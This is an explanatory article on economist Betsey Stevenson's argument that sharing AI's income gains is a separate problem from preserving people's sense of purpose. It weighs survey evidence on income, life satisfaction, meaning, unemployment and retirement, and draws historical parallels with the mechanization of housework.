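# Betsey Stevenson on finding meaning and purpose if AI reduces the need to work

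## Why Stevenson treats purpose as a separate question from income

Betsey Stevenson, an American labor economist at the University of Michigan, argues that sharing out the income from artificial intelligence is a separate problem from finding purpose, the sense that one's life has meaning, and that money can solve the first without solving the second. She has written since 2017 about what people would do with their lives if AI took over much of their paid work. Her position draws on both her government service and her research on happiness. She was chief economist of the US Department of Labor in 2010 and 2011 and served on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2015, according to the biography in Kotlikoff's podcast episode *Betsy Stevenson, Former Department of Labor Chief Economist* (2026). With the economist Justin Wolfers, she has also used surveys from around the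 world to study how happiness varies with income.

Stevenson makes the argument mainly in two book chapters, both written for conferences of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019) came out of a September 2017 conference. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* dates from September 2025 and considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms humans at intellectual tasks in general. She returned to the subject in *Ikigai* (2025), a set of slides discussing a Japanese government paper about purpose, and in a talk at Michigan in December 2025. Her essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) appeared the day after the talk.

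### The two questions

Stevenson ends the first chapter by separating two questions in the debate about automation. The employment question is whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots take their jobs. The income question is whether a society can find a stable and fair distribution of income. She thinks much of the argument over automation and jobs is really about how people will spend their time, and that it goes wrong when people treat the two questions as one. Someone who fears unemployment may worry about paying the rent or about having nothing to do, and a monthly check helps only with the first worry.

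For the state of expert opinion she turns to a panel of economists at leading American universities, which the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polls on policy questions. In September 2017 the school asked 41 of them whether robots and AI would probably create benefits large enough to compensate the workers who lost wages. Nobody disagreed and 10 percent were uncertain, though the most common answer was "agree" and not "strongly agree". Stevenson concludes that the money will exist. She is less confident that governments would pay it out. The share of income going to the top 1 percent of Americans has risen from around 10 percent in 1980 to nearly 20 percent, she notes, while the share of the bottom half has fallen from 20 percent to 12. (Her later proposal for sharing the gains is a "digital dividend", a regular public payment out of taxes on data use and AI profits.)

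In the same poll, the economists split on whether robots and AI would substantially increase the number of workers in advanced countries who are unemployed for long periods, with job training and labor market institutions held fixed. About 44 percent expected this, 26 percent did not, and 31 percent were uncertain. Yet in February 2014, 88 percent of the panel, weighted by confidence, had agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Stevenson sees no contradiction. She writes that new jobs arise in the long run as people grow richer and learn new skills, even if hours of paid work have drifted down, but that there is often disruption in the short run, which the 2017 responses reflected.

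None of these poll questions mentioned purpose. The panel judged wages and unemployment, before the current generation of AI systems existed. Stevenson herself interprets her colleagues' worry about jobs as an underlying worry about purpose, and her most direct support is a comment from one panelist, Robert Hall: "Those not in the labor force are unhappy and inclined to opioids." Hall's remark may well be accurate about Americans without work in 2017, but it doesn't show whether they were unhappy because they had no job, or whether ill health or poverty had left them both jobless and unhappy.

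The distinction matters in practice because Stevenson thinks lost income should be easier to fix than lost status. She is concerned with workers in midlife. Schools can train children for an economy where machines do much of the work, but older workers resist starting over. They mourn what they have lost and resent a definition of progress that leaves them diminished. She mostly leaves unstated why status is harder to restore, but the reason is probably that a government can transfer money between households but can't transfer status, which depends on what other people think a person contributes.

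In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Ioana Marinescu, the economist who commented on the second chapter, argues that the social safety net and new policies can replace the income from a job, especially if AI makes the economy much more productive, but that a job's contribution to happiness and meaning may be harder to replace. She cites a randomized trial of a guaranteed income, from which she concludes that more money alone does not necessarily raise well-being in the long run. Replacing income is still not easy, and Stevenson's own figures on the top 1 percent cover forty years in which the United States did not manage to do it.

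### Income and life satisfaction

The first chapter offers almost no data on purpose. The second gives an empirical basis for separating purpose from income, using data on whether income affects life satisfaction and purpose in the same way.

Stevenson's 2025 conference draft, which contains the data on satisfaction and purpose, may differ from her chapter in the finished volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The University of Chicago Press scheduled the volume for 21 September 2026. In its opening chapter, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the editors Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek credit Stevenson with a "three-phase framework" that runs from job transformation through economic restructuring to existential reimagining. The draft contains no such framework.

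Life satisfaction is how people rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The Gallup World Poll, which covers most of the world's countries, asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to name the step they stand on. Stevenson compares each country's average answer from 2019 to 2021 with its GDP per person in 2020 and finds a correlation of roughly 0.8. The relation is a straight line when income is on a logarithmic scale, so equal percentage gains in income go with equal gains in satisfaction, and each additional dollar goes with a smaller gain than the one before.

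A made-up example shows how much this matters for distribution. Let W be a household's life satisfaction and y its income, with a and b as constants:

W = a + b ln(y)

Transferring $1,000 from a household with $200,000 a year to one with $20,000 changes the richer household's satisfaction by b × ln(199,000/200,000), or about −0.0050b, and the poorer household's by b × ln(21,000/20,000), or about +0.0488b. The transfer adds nearly ten times as much satisfaction as it removes, whatever the value of b. In her slides, Stevenson puts b at about 0.35, with satisfaction measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread, so doubling any household's income is associated with a gain of about 0.24. The $200,000 needed to double one income of $200,000 could instead double ten incomes of $20,000, and each of the ten poorer households would gain as much as the single richer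 one.

This reasoning underlies her claim that an AI boom could raise average well-being a great deal if people share the proceeds widely, but not much if they don't. In a McKinsey Global Institute podcast episode with Wolfers, *Forward Thinking on bringing the joy to economics*, she acknowledged that the richer person loses something under redistribution, but much less than the poorer person gains.

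Economists have argued about this curve for half a century. The older view, the Easterlin paradox, is that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but richer countries are no happier than poorer ones, so only relative income matters. A later version is that income matters up to about $15,000 per person but not beyond. Stevenson and Wolfers reject both. They report a slope of about 0.35 whether they compare people within a country, rich countries with poor ones, one country at different dates, or fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones.

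Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found instead that satisfaction climbs with GDP per person up to about $15,000 and then flattens. They assumed no particular shape for the curve and removed fixed differences between countries. Stevenson's reply rests on her 2013 paper with Wolfers, which split the countries into a poorer and a richer half and found that satisfaction rises somewhat more steeply with the logarithm of GDP per person in the richer half. The dispute matters for AGI because the countries likely to gain income first are already far above $15,000. If Proto and Rustichini are right, more income would do little for satisfaction in those countries, and Stevenson's contrast between satisfaction and purpose would be faint there.

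The curve also shows who is satisfied, which is not quite the same as showing what a transfer would do. The arithmetic of the $1,000 transfer is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Wolfers said on the McKinsey podcast that he and Stevenson do not know whether rich countries are happier because of income itself, fewer child deaths, a sense of security or the welfare state. The guaranteed-income trial that Marinescu cites is another reason for caution. Stevenson herself attaches the condition "all else equal". In the United States, the share of people who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s even though the economy also grew, and she suspects that loneliness and the concentration of income gains at the top are part of the reason.

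### Income and purpose

Psychologists distinguish hedonic well-being, which consists of pleasure or happiness, from eudaimonic well-being, which consists of purpose, pride, interest and the use of one's abilities. Stevenson thinks people are worried about eudaimonic well-being when they worry about a world in which machines meet every need.

Her main evidence is another Gallup question: "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analyzed the answers in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014). Their data came from the 2007 poll, which covered more than 140,000 people in 132 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. Life satisfaction was much higher in the wealthy countries, but purpose was higher in the poor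 ones. Stevenson finds that a country's GDP per person has little connection with the answers to other eudaimonic questions, which ask whether people felt proud of something they did yesterday, did something interesting or felt bored.

Oishi and Diener tested whether religion helped to explain the gap in purpose between poor and rich countries, using a Gallup question about whether religion was an important part of people's daily lives. People in poor countries said yes more often. Richer countries also had more education, fewer children per family and more individualistic attitudes, all of which were associated with less purpose, but religiosity still helped to explain the gap after controlling for these differences. Stevenson writes that the negative relationship between income and meaning disappears once Oishi and Diener account for religiosity. They are more cautious in their abstract,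 writing that religiosity explains the gap "in part".

If the religious explanation is right, higher income does not itself destroy purpose, because poverty is not what gives people in poor countries their sense of meaning. But the Gallup pattern is then not evidence for friends, caregiving and community, the sources of purpose Stevenson stresses most. These may give purpose to people without faith, though the comparison of 132 countries does not show that they do.

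Stevenson draws on Japanese research into *ikigai*, an everyday word for what makes life worth living. It need not be a job, and people often find it in family, a hobby, faith or a craft. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much ikigai they feel, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (the fullest). Stevenson cites an analysis of the results by Hironobu Ueda, Terumasa Nishihara and Rei Ando of the Cabinet Office's economic institute. They found that people with higher incomes tend to feel more ikigai, but that income is much more strongly linked to life satisfaction. Ikigai tracked relationships, while life satisfaction tracked financial and material circumstances. Volunteering and community events mattered far more for ikigai than income did. People with high ikigai scores took part often, and people with low scores seldom or never did.

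This is closer to her argument than anything in the Gallup data, because it compares individuals and measures community life directly. But it doesn't show which comes first, since volunteering may give people a purpose, and people who already have one may be more willing to volunteer.

### From country averages to individual lives

A pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a poor country 92 percent of the poorer half and 96 percent of the richer half say their lives have a purpose, and that in a rich country the figures are 80 and 88 percent. The rich country has the lower average, 84 percent compared with 94, but in both countries the richer half is more likely to report a purpose.

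Real data show this kind of reversal for a closely related pair of measures. According to the research synthesis *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, people who see more meaning in their lives also tend to be more satisfied, but across nations the correlation between average meaning and average satisfaction is −0.33. Similarly, religious people are typically happier than others, but the most religious countries tend to be less happy, perhaps because people rely on religion where life is hard.

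Studies of individuals partly support Stevenson. Steptoe and Fancourt (2020), in *An outcome-wide analysis of bidirectional associations between changes in meaningfulness of life*, followed 5,694 people in England, with an average age of about 67, who rated in 2012 and again in 2014 how worthwhile they found the things they did. Ratings tended to rise among those who started with more income and wealth and among those who started with close relationships, friends and volunteer work, so purpose was linked to money as well as to the social ties Stevenson emphasizes.

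In *Socioeconomic Status and Psychological Well-Being*, by contrast, income, education and occupation did not predict purpose, but where people placed themselves on a ladder of social standing did. When the researchers added separate ladders for income, education and occupation, the occupational ladder had the strongest link with purpose and the income ladder had almost none. That fits Stevenson's early hunch that losing status is different from losing income. It fits less well with her hope that people can have purpose without paid work, since purpose was most strongly linked to occupational standing.

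Even if money helps people find purpose, the link between income and purpose may also be weak because some people accept lower pay for meaningful work. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast, Stevenson described her best friend, who trained as a lawyer and could have gone into corporate law but chose to represent low-income victims of domestic violence. As Stevenson put it, her friend took part of her pay in meaning. Choices like this put people with a strong sense of purpose lower on the income scale, which makes income look less useful for purpose than it is, since the friend had this choice because of an expensive education. If AI paid everyone's bills, many more people might be able to choose as she did.

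Stevenson writes that income is "insufficient" for meaning, but she rejects the reading that income is bad for it. Her explanation for the low purpose scores of rich countries is that the pursuit of income can crowd out volunteering, friendships and church, so the cause would be how people earn money rather than the money itself. In her slides, she also asks whether purpose is really less tied to resources than satisfaction is, or whether the questions fail to capture the same idea in different countries. The Gallup question on purpose allows only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot separate a faint sense of purpose from a strong one, whereas the satisfaction ladder has eleven steps.

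She was less careful in her December 2025 talk. According to the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026), she noted that purpose is negatively related to a country's GDP. The article presents this as disproving the idea that work is related to happiness, and it quotes her as saying that most American workers do not get meaning from their work. The relationship with GDP does not disprove that idea, because GDP measures how much a country produces, and people in poor countries work too, often for long hours. People in rich countries could have a low sense of purpose whether jobs are a large source of purpose, a small one or none.

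Japanese data bear more directly on work, but the results are mixed. Stevenson's slides report that in the ikigai survey, having a job had no statistically significant relation to ikigai, although people who were satisfied with their jobs scored higher. A separate government survey of 10,633 people in March 2025 asked whether respondents felt they were leading a fulfilling life. Among those without a spouse, regular employees scored highest, followed by irregular workers and then people without work, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *2025 Survey Report on Satisfaction and Quality of Life* (2025). Among married respondents, women in regular jobs scored higher than other women. People without jobs may have scored lower because of their health or income as much as because they lacked a job, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate these causes. Following the same people before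 and after they stop working can separate them better.

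## What losing a job and retiring do to well-being

People who stop working lose several things at once. Stevenson describes a job as a bundle of income, daily structure, social identity, a community of coworkers and, for many people, a sense of purpose. When people need a job to survive, she writes, the income matters most. Workers with more marketable skills can get a better bundle, and they take part of it as enjoyable or meaningful work. In economists' terms, meaning is a "normal good", something people choose more of as they grow richer.

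Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cleaner can choose between a dull job at $30,000 and a more meaningful one at $25,000, and an engineer between a dull job at $150,000 and a more meaningful one at $125,000. The meaningful job pays each of them a sixth less, but the cleaner who takes it may fall behind on the rent. If most cleaners therefore take the dull job and most engineers the meaningful one, more skilled workers will have more purpose at work, even though both groups want it equally.

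Stevenson supports the link between skill and purpose by citing a 2021 paper by Weston, Hill and Cardador, who examined how the characteristics of people's work affect their sense of purpose. Such an effect would fit her account, and it would mean that some jobs give people a purpose they could lose with the job.

People who lose a job lose everything the job provided, while retirees usually keep a pension income and a respected place in society. The evidence on the two seems to conflict, because job loss makes people less satisfied and less healthy, but some poorer workers gain a sense of purpose when they retire.

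### Losing a job

In her first chapter, Stevenson quotes Robert Hall's remark about unhappiness and opioids among people "not in the labor force". Labor statisticians use that phrase for people who neither have a job nor are looking for one, such as retirees, students, full-time parents and people too ill to work. They count the unemployed, who are looking for work, as part of the labor force. Taken literally, Hall's remark includes contented retirees but excludes laid-off workers who are looking for a new job.

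In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reviewed studies of people without ordinary jobs to see what the findings imply for a future with advanced AI. They conclude that unemployment lowers both life satisfaction and mental health, that lost income explains only part of the damage, and that the damage grows the longer unemployment lasts. Day-to-day mood often holds steady, partly because many people do not enjoy their hours at work.

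Studies of factory closures and mass layoffs find that job loss itself harms well-being. These events help to separate the effect of losing a job from that of poor health, because an employer who shuts a whole plant dismisses healthy and sick workers alike.

Marinescu, in her comment on Stevenson's second chapter, cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, who used administrative records and found that job loss significantly increases mortality. She takes this as a sign that being without a job is itself bad for people, contrary to the basic economic model, in which work is a burden that wages compensate for. But she notes that displaced workers typically face long spells of unemployment and lower earnings. Money troubles could account for some of the deaths, so the study is stronger evidence for the danger of losing a job than for the danger of losing one's purpose.

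In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, a survey of the research, Susskind (2023) reports that life satisfaction falls substantially with unemployment even after researchers control for the drop in income. He also describes the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression and three-quarters of families had nobody in work by 1932. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found growing apathy there. Although they had more free time than ever, the villagers borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and the men walked more slowly in the street.

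Stevenson writes that for people to thrive after AGI, job loss must not also bring the loss of their other roles in the community. In Marienthal, villagers who lost their jobs also withdrew from community life, but they were poor as well, so it is hard to say how much of their withdrawal came from idleness. The case supports her warning, but it is also evidence against expecting people to turn to civic life simply because they have the time.

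Neither of Stevenson's chapters cites a study of how unemployment affects well-being. The 2019 chapter has only five references, two of them to the polls of economists. The 2025 chapter has many more, including research on retirement and job characteristics. The lack of unemployment research is a serious gap because it is the best evidence that work matters to people apart from the pay, which is the view Stevenson wants to revise.

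### Retiring

Stevenson cites a 2021 paper by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans as evidence that lower-income workers gain meaning and purpose when they retire. If so, their jobs must have given them little purpose that they couldn't find elsewhere.

Simple comparisons suggest the opposite. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, compared 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60 and found that the fully retired had a lower sense of purpose than those still working. Partly retired people scored about the same as workers. An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, also found less purpose among retirees, according to the review *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*.

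Yemiscigil and colleagues found the same negative correlation between retirement and purpose in a national American survey of health and retirement. But when they used a quasi-experimental method, they found that retirement increased purpose, especially among people of low socioeconomic status and in the early years of retirement. This method relies on something that pushes some people into retirement for reasons unrelated to their sense of purpose, such as reaching the age when a pension begins.

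Retirement can appear to lower people's sense of purpose even when it raises it, because people often retire when something has gone wrong. Best and Hill list illness, cognitive decline, pressure to leave and dismissal among the reasons. Suppose retirement raises everyone's purpose by 0.2 points, illness lowers it by 1 point, and half of retirees but only a tenth of workers are ill. Retirees then average 0.3 points below a healthy worker (0.2 − 0.5), while workers average 0.1 points below. A survey would show retirees 0.2 points behind workers, even though retirement raised every retiree's purpose.

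The quasi-experimental result is therefore stronger evidence than the raw comparison, and it supports Stevenson's view. But it concerns people near the end of their working lives, and a gain in the first years might not last. Chan and colleagues cover a wider range of retirement studies and conclude that retirees generally report high well-being if they chose to retire. They also see a risk of cognitive decline and possibly a small drop in purpose. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* reviews earlier research on life satisfaction, in which some studies find that retirees are more satisfied than workers, particularly at first, and others find no effect.

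### Why retirees do better than the unemployed

People who lose a job and people who retire both lose their working routine and their coworkers, so those losses alone cannot explain why retirees usually fare better. The table compares both groups with people who go straight from unemployment into retirement.

| Change | Income | Routine and coworkers | Choice | Social standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
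| Losing a job | Falls, with no certain end | Lost | None | Others still expect the person to work |
| Retiring from a job | A pension replaces part of it | Lost | Often the person's own | Others accept that the person has finished work |
| Retiring from unemployment | May stay the same | Already gone | Depends on age and pension rules | Changes from jobless to retired |

Chan and colleagues give choice the most weight. People who retire against their will tend to be lonelier and less satisfied than those who retire by choice, as the Polish paper also reports. Similarly, the well-being of people supported by their partners depends more on whether they wanted the arrangement than on whether they work. Secure income matters too. Unemployment does less harm in countries with strong safety nets, and a pension, unlike most unemployment benefits, doesn't run out.

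The third group makes it possible to test social approval separately. In a 2014 paper, which Stevenson does not cite, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied unemployed Germans who retired, and so had no job before or after the change. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people who reach retirement age can become happier even if neither their income nor their routine changes. On the identity explanation, they feel better because they now count as pensioners instead of jobless workers, and no longer fall short of what others expect of them.

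Retirement also ends the search for a job and the worry about never finding one, so a new identity may not explain the whole gain. The gain is also in general well-being, and a retired person can stop feeling ashamed without finding a purpose. Still, the result supports Stevenson's case, because if part of the pain of unemployment comes from a norm that adults should work, that part could shrink in a society where few people had to.

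How soon it would shrink depends on how AI displaces workers. Chan and colleagues expect the norm to persist in the short run, and in places where some people lose their jobs to AI while their neighbors keep theirs. Marienthal gives another reason to doubt that it would shrink quickly. Most families in the village had nobody in work, so unemployment could hardly have marked anyone out as a failure, yet the villagers became apathetic. Poverty may have been to blame, and so may the loss of the other things a job provides.

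### Whether most American workers get meaning from their jobs

Stevenson claimed in her December 2025 keynote that most American workers do not get meaning from their work. The relation between purpose and GDP cannot establish this. According to the Ford School, she also said in the talk that meaning comes from people's connections to each other in their community. She is more guarded in her 2025 chapter, where she writes that work provides structure, identity and purpose "for many people", and that the connection between work and meaning may be stronger for today's knowledge workers than for anyone before them.

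Survey results about jobs vary with the question asked. Susskind cites American surveys in which half of workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 70 percent are "not engaged" or "actively disengaged" at work. In seventeen advanced economies, 25 percent of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their life meaning. In one British survey, almost 40 percent of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, by Zhou, Davies and colleagues, describes a 2024 British survey in which nearly 70 percent of employees called their work meaningful. These results are compatible, because a person can find a job meaningful without naming it first among the things that make life worthwhile. They are consistent with Stevenson's view that work is seldom the main source of meaning, but they do not establish that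 most American workers get no meaning from it.

Americans' opinions about work in general are further from Stevenson's. Chan and colleagues cite a poll in which 67 percent agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, an October 2026 survey of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found widespread fear that AI will take the meaning out of work. Someone can hold these beliefs about what people need while getting little from their own job.

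The most detailed recent evidence comes from Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind. For Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, the polling organization More in Common questioned 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers rated how important various things were to their working life, and Jacobs sorted them by whatever they rated highest:

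| What workers rated highest | All four countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 34% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 38% |
| Belonging and socializing at work | 23% | 18% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 11% |

The American figures support Stevenson's view more than the averages do. Pay is the most common priority in the United States, and only about a third of workers put purpose first, but 62 percent put something other than pay first. For 18 percent of Americans the priority is community at work, which fits her emphasis on connections between people. *The Social Workplace* (2024), a series of surveys sponsored by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that many Americans now find at work the meaning that family, community and religion once gave them. But people who rely on work for community could lose much of it if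 they lose their jobs.

Jacobs's categories have two weaknesses that matter here. He asked workers what they consider important, not what their jobs give them, so someone who packs boxes all day and longs for a job with a purpose could be placed in the purpose group. His method also moves people out of the pay group. About a third of the workers he classified gave their top score to two or three categories, and he placed each of them in whichever of those categories got the fewest top scores overall. Because pay gets the most top scores, a worker who gave one to both pay and purpose counts as motivated by purpose. Jacobs says his comparisons between the groups hold without this rule, but the sizes of the groups depend on it.

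### What it would take to make people quit

Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. The offers ranged from 60 to 120 percent of their current salary, in steps of ten points, with benefits such as health care and pensions preserved. A slight majority would leave for 80 percent of their salary or less, and about three-quarters would for their full salary. One in five refused every offer.

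He interprets the answers with a simple model. Let M be a worker's salary, N the value of everything else the job provides, N₀ the value of everything other than money in the worker's life without that job, and α the value of an extra dollar. The smallest guaranteed income T that would persuade the worker to leave is then

T = M + (N − N₀)/α

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year. If the job's purpose and companionship are worth $6,000 a year more to her than what she would have outside it, she will ask for $66,000 a year to leave, or 110 percent of her salary. If life outside the job is worth $18,000 a year more to her than its purpose and companionship, she will leave for $42,000 a year, or 70 percent.

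The answer therefore depends on the difference between N and N₀. A nurse may find great meaning in nursing and still accept 80 percent of her salary to leave, because she expects to find more in raising her children. On this reading, most workers in the survey think that, apart from the money, they would gain at least as much as they would lose by leaving their present job. This is the best support for Stevenson in Jacobs's data because it doesn't require anyone's job to be meaningless.

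But some people who accepted the offer may have wanted a different job, with the guaranteed income to fall back on. In a separate question, Jacobs asked how people would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Among those who put status first, 55 percent said they would look for other paid work or start a business, compared with 46 percent of those who put purpose or community first and 39 percent of those who put pay first.

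That a fifth of workers refused every offer counts against her keynote claim, though less than it first appears to. About 18 percent of American workers refused. The average is higher because of India, where 29 percent refused and the online sample was mostly university graduates. Workers who put purpose first refused more often (23 percent) than those who put pay first (14 percent). After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, Jacobs estimates that the purpose group asks for roughly 2 to 6 percentage points more of their salary, or about $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a typical American salary of $60,000.

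Income made little difference. Purpose came first for 32 percent of workers in low-income households and 34 percent in high-income ones, and the shares who refused every offer were 21 and 22 percent. The similar shares putting purpose first are compatible with Stevenson's view of meaning as a normal good, because a cleaner and an engineer may want meaning equally even if only the engineer can afford it. The refusals are harder to explain on her account, because poorer workers should be more willing to leave their jobs if those jobs offer much less besides money. Still, an extra 20 percent is a smaller sum on a low salary and may be easier to turn down.

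Nobody in the survey left a job, and Jacobs warns that people may overstate their attachment to work when they don't have to act on their answer. Some may also have refused the offer because they doubted that anyone would pay them for life, which could explain why 14 percent of those who work mainly for the money turned down more money for not working. Jacobs also tested whether people refused because they expected future raises. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since younger workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for less than older ones.

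Chan and colleagues report that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. Jacobs found that most people would quit for a guaranteed income, but those respondents could have the income only if they left their jobs, while lottery winners who stay at work keep both the prize and the salary. A basic income paid to everyone, whether or not they work, would be more like the lottery prize.

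## What happened when machines took over housework and physical labor

Lottery winners and retirees leave work one at a time, while most adults around them keep their jobs. To see what happens when machines take over the work of a whole group, Stevenson looks mainly at American housewives in the mid-twentieth century. She makes the same comparison in the Pushkin podcast episode *Finding Meaning (and Money) in the AI Age*.

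In research on unemployment, the effects of lost wages are hard to separate from those of other losses. The mechanization of housework avoids this problem because a housewife whose family bought a washing machine lost no wages. If her days then seemed to have less purpose, lost pay cannot have been the reason.

### Housework after the washing machine

Law and custom kept many women out of paid work and limited their control over money and marriage. Stevenson writes that within those limits, women found meaning and dignity in their ties to family, neighbors and congregations, and in skilled work at home. They made and mended clothes, washed them by hand, beat rugs on outdoor lines and cooked from raw ingredients. They also bartered goods and services and took what paid work they could get.

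In Stevenson's account, washing machines, vacuum cleaners, dishwashers and processed food at first raised standards instead of freeing a great deal of time. Families came to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. Women worked long hours to provide them, although much of this extra work was not necessary in the way that washing by hand had been. Before new roles opened up, many women felt what she calls a "meaning gap": they were as busy as ever, but their work no longer served a purpose they found compelling.

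Stevenson's main figure is that mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, more than mothers and fathers combined spend today. Her source, Pew Research Center's *Modern Parenthood* (2013), supports this if "today" means 2011, when fathers did about 10 hours and mothers about 18, for a total of about 28. But she gives no figure from before the machines arrived, so readers can't tell from the 1965 figure whether standards had risen or how much time the machines had already saved.

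Pew Research Center suggests that housework declined after 1965 because appliances became more common and women who took jobs had less time for chores. The second reason implies that households accepted lower standards once women took jobs. Mothers' housework fell by about 14 hours a week between 1965 and 2011, while their paid work rose by about 13 hours, from roughly 8 to 21. They also spent more time on child care. Mothers' total paid and unpaid work rose from 51 hours a week to about 53, and fathers' from 49 to 54, according to another chapter of the Pew Research Center (2013) report.

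### Friedan, Greer and the move into jobs

In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), the American writer Betty Friedan called the housewives' discontent the "problem that has no name". According to Stevenson, Friedan wanted women to use the time that machines could save to build an identity around education, civic life, creative and intellectual pursuits and, for many, paid work. Marriage and motherhood could remain part of that identity, but not all of it. Stevenson says Friedan did not blame the vacuum cleaner for the discontent or want to go back to beating rugs.

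Germaine Greer, an Australian feminist writer, worried that women were exchanging one narrow measure of worth, perfect housekeeping, for another, career success. In 1999 she wrote that she had not fought to free women from vacuum cleaners "to get them onto the board of Hoover". She criticized a feminism that let paid work determine women's worth to themselves and to society. Drawing on Greer, Stevenson asks whether a society that equates human value with productivity, at home or in the market, can ever give people purpose. She thinks the question applies to AI as well.

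What followed was closer to Friedan's remedy, mostly in the form of paid work. Stevenson writes that women's labor force participation, the share of women working or looking for work, surged from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. The endpoint matches official figures compiled by Toossi and Morisi at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which participation peaked at 60.0 percent in 1999. The starting point dates from the late 1940s. Demo Memo (2020), a blog that reproduces the Bureau's data, gives 32.7 percent for 1948, but by 1963, when Friedan's book appeared, the rate had already reached 38.3 percent.

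The date matters because Stevenson presents the surge as the result of women rebuilding their identities after the meaning gap. Women in their late forties and early fifties were taking jobs in large numbers before Friedan had named the problem:

| Women's labor force participation | 1950 | 1963 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 25 to 34 | 34.0% | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Ages 45 to 54 | 37.9% | 50.6% | 71.2% |

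The younger women, who were more likely to have small children at home, mostly entered the workforce after 1963, which better fits the sequence Stevenson describes. But Toossi and Morisi also point to economic growth, which increased employers' demand for labor, so a search for purpose was not the only cause.

In her 2019 chapter, Stevenson used the same history to make a different point. During the 1970s, women stopped sewing clothes and baking pies from scratch, bought clothes and cake mixes instead, and took paid jobs. She asked whether this meant more work or less, since much of the work had moved from the home into the market, and employment statistics count only work in the market. She suspected that America had fewer childcare workers than forty years earlier, if every stay-at-home mother counted as one. The chapter treated the change as a shift in where people worked and did not mention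 a meaning gap. The idea that women had also lost a source of purpose came later.

### Men whose standing rested on physical work

Stevenson's second case concerns men. For generations, she writes, physical labor and steady earnings gave men their standing in society and their role in the family. Then employers began to pay more for cognitive skills, social skills and formal qualifications, fewer families depended on a single breadwinner, and women entered jobs that had long excluded them. Men trained for manual work often could not keep their status in the new economy. Too often, those who lost their jobs or had only unstable work also withdrew from their roles as partners, parents, neighbors and volunteers.

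The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were outside the labor force rose from 3.5 percent in 1950 to 11.7 percent in 2015, according to official data reported by Toossi and Morisi. But fathers in general did not withdraw from family life as the breadwinner role weakened. Pew Research Center found that between 1965 and 2011 they nearly tripled their time on child care, from 2.5 to 7.3 hours a week, and more than doubled their housework. A smaller group may have withdrawn, but Stevenson cites no study that follows such men, and some of them may have lost their jobs because their health or marriages had already failed.

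She sees something similar in the early Industrial Revolution. Between about 1760 and 1840, British output per person grew while workers' wages barely rose. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the Engels pause. Stevenson argues that the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery, and the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, were protesting as much about status, identity and control as about pay. The Chartists are the better example because their demands were political. The Luddites' motives are harder to separate, since machines threatened both their wages and their standing as skilled craftsmen.

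### From the kitchen to the office

Stevenson expects AI to affect workplaces in two phases, much as appliances affected housework. In the first, AI cuts the time and expertise a task needs, and employers respond by asking for more and better work, faster. An analyst who used to write one report a week might have to produce five. She warns that workers could lose autonomy in this phase and their work could become more solitary.

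In the second phase, knowledge workers find less meaning in their work. People judge their own competence partly by their craft, their effort and how scarce their skills are. Once AI can do acceptable work quickly, those signs no longer show that someone is valuable, and people may feel unneeded even while average income rises. For example, an analyst may still be employed to write reports that her clients could have had in much the same form without her.

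Stevenson bases this forecast on the household case and offers no data on AI at work. Recent research suggests that the second phase could be worse for knowledge workers than it was for housewives. Appliances mostly took over drudgery, but *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) finds that exposure to AI tends to be higher in tasks that workers link to creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to do the work. It describes the central risk as "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, but also argues that designers could build systems that leave authorship and final judgment to people.

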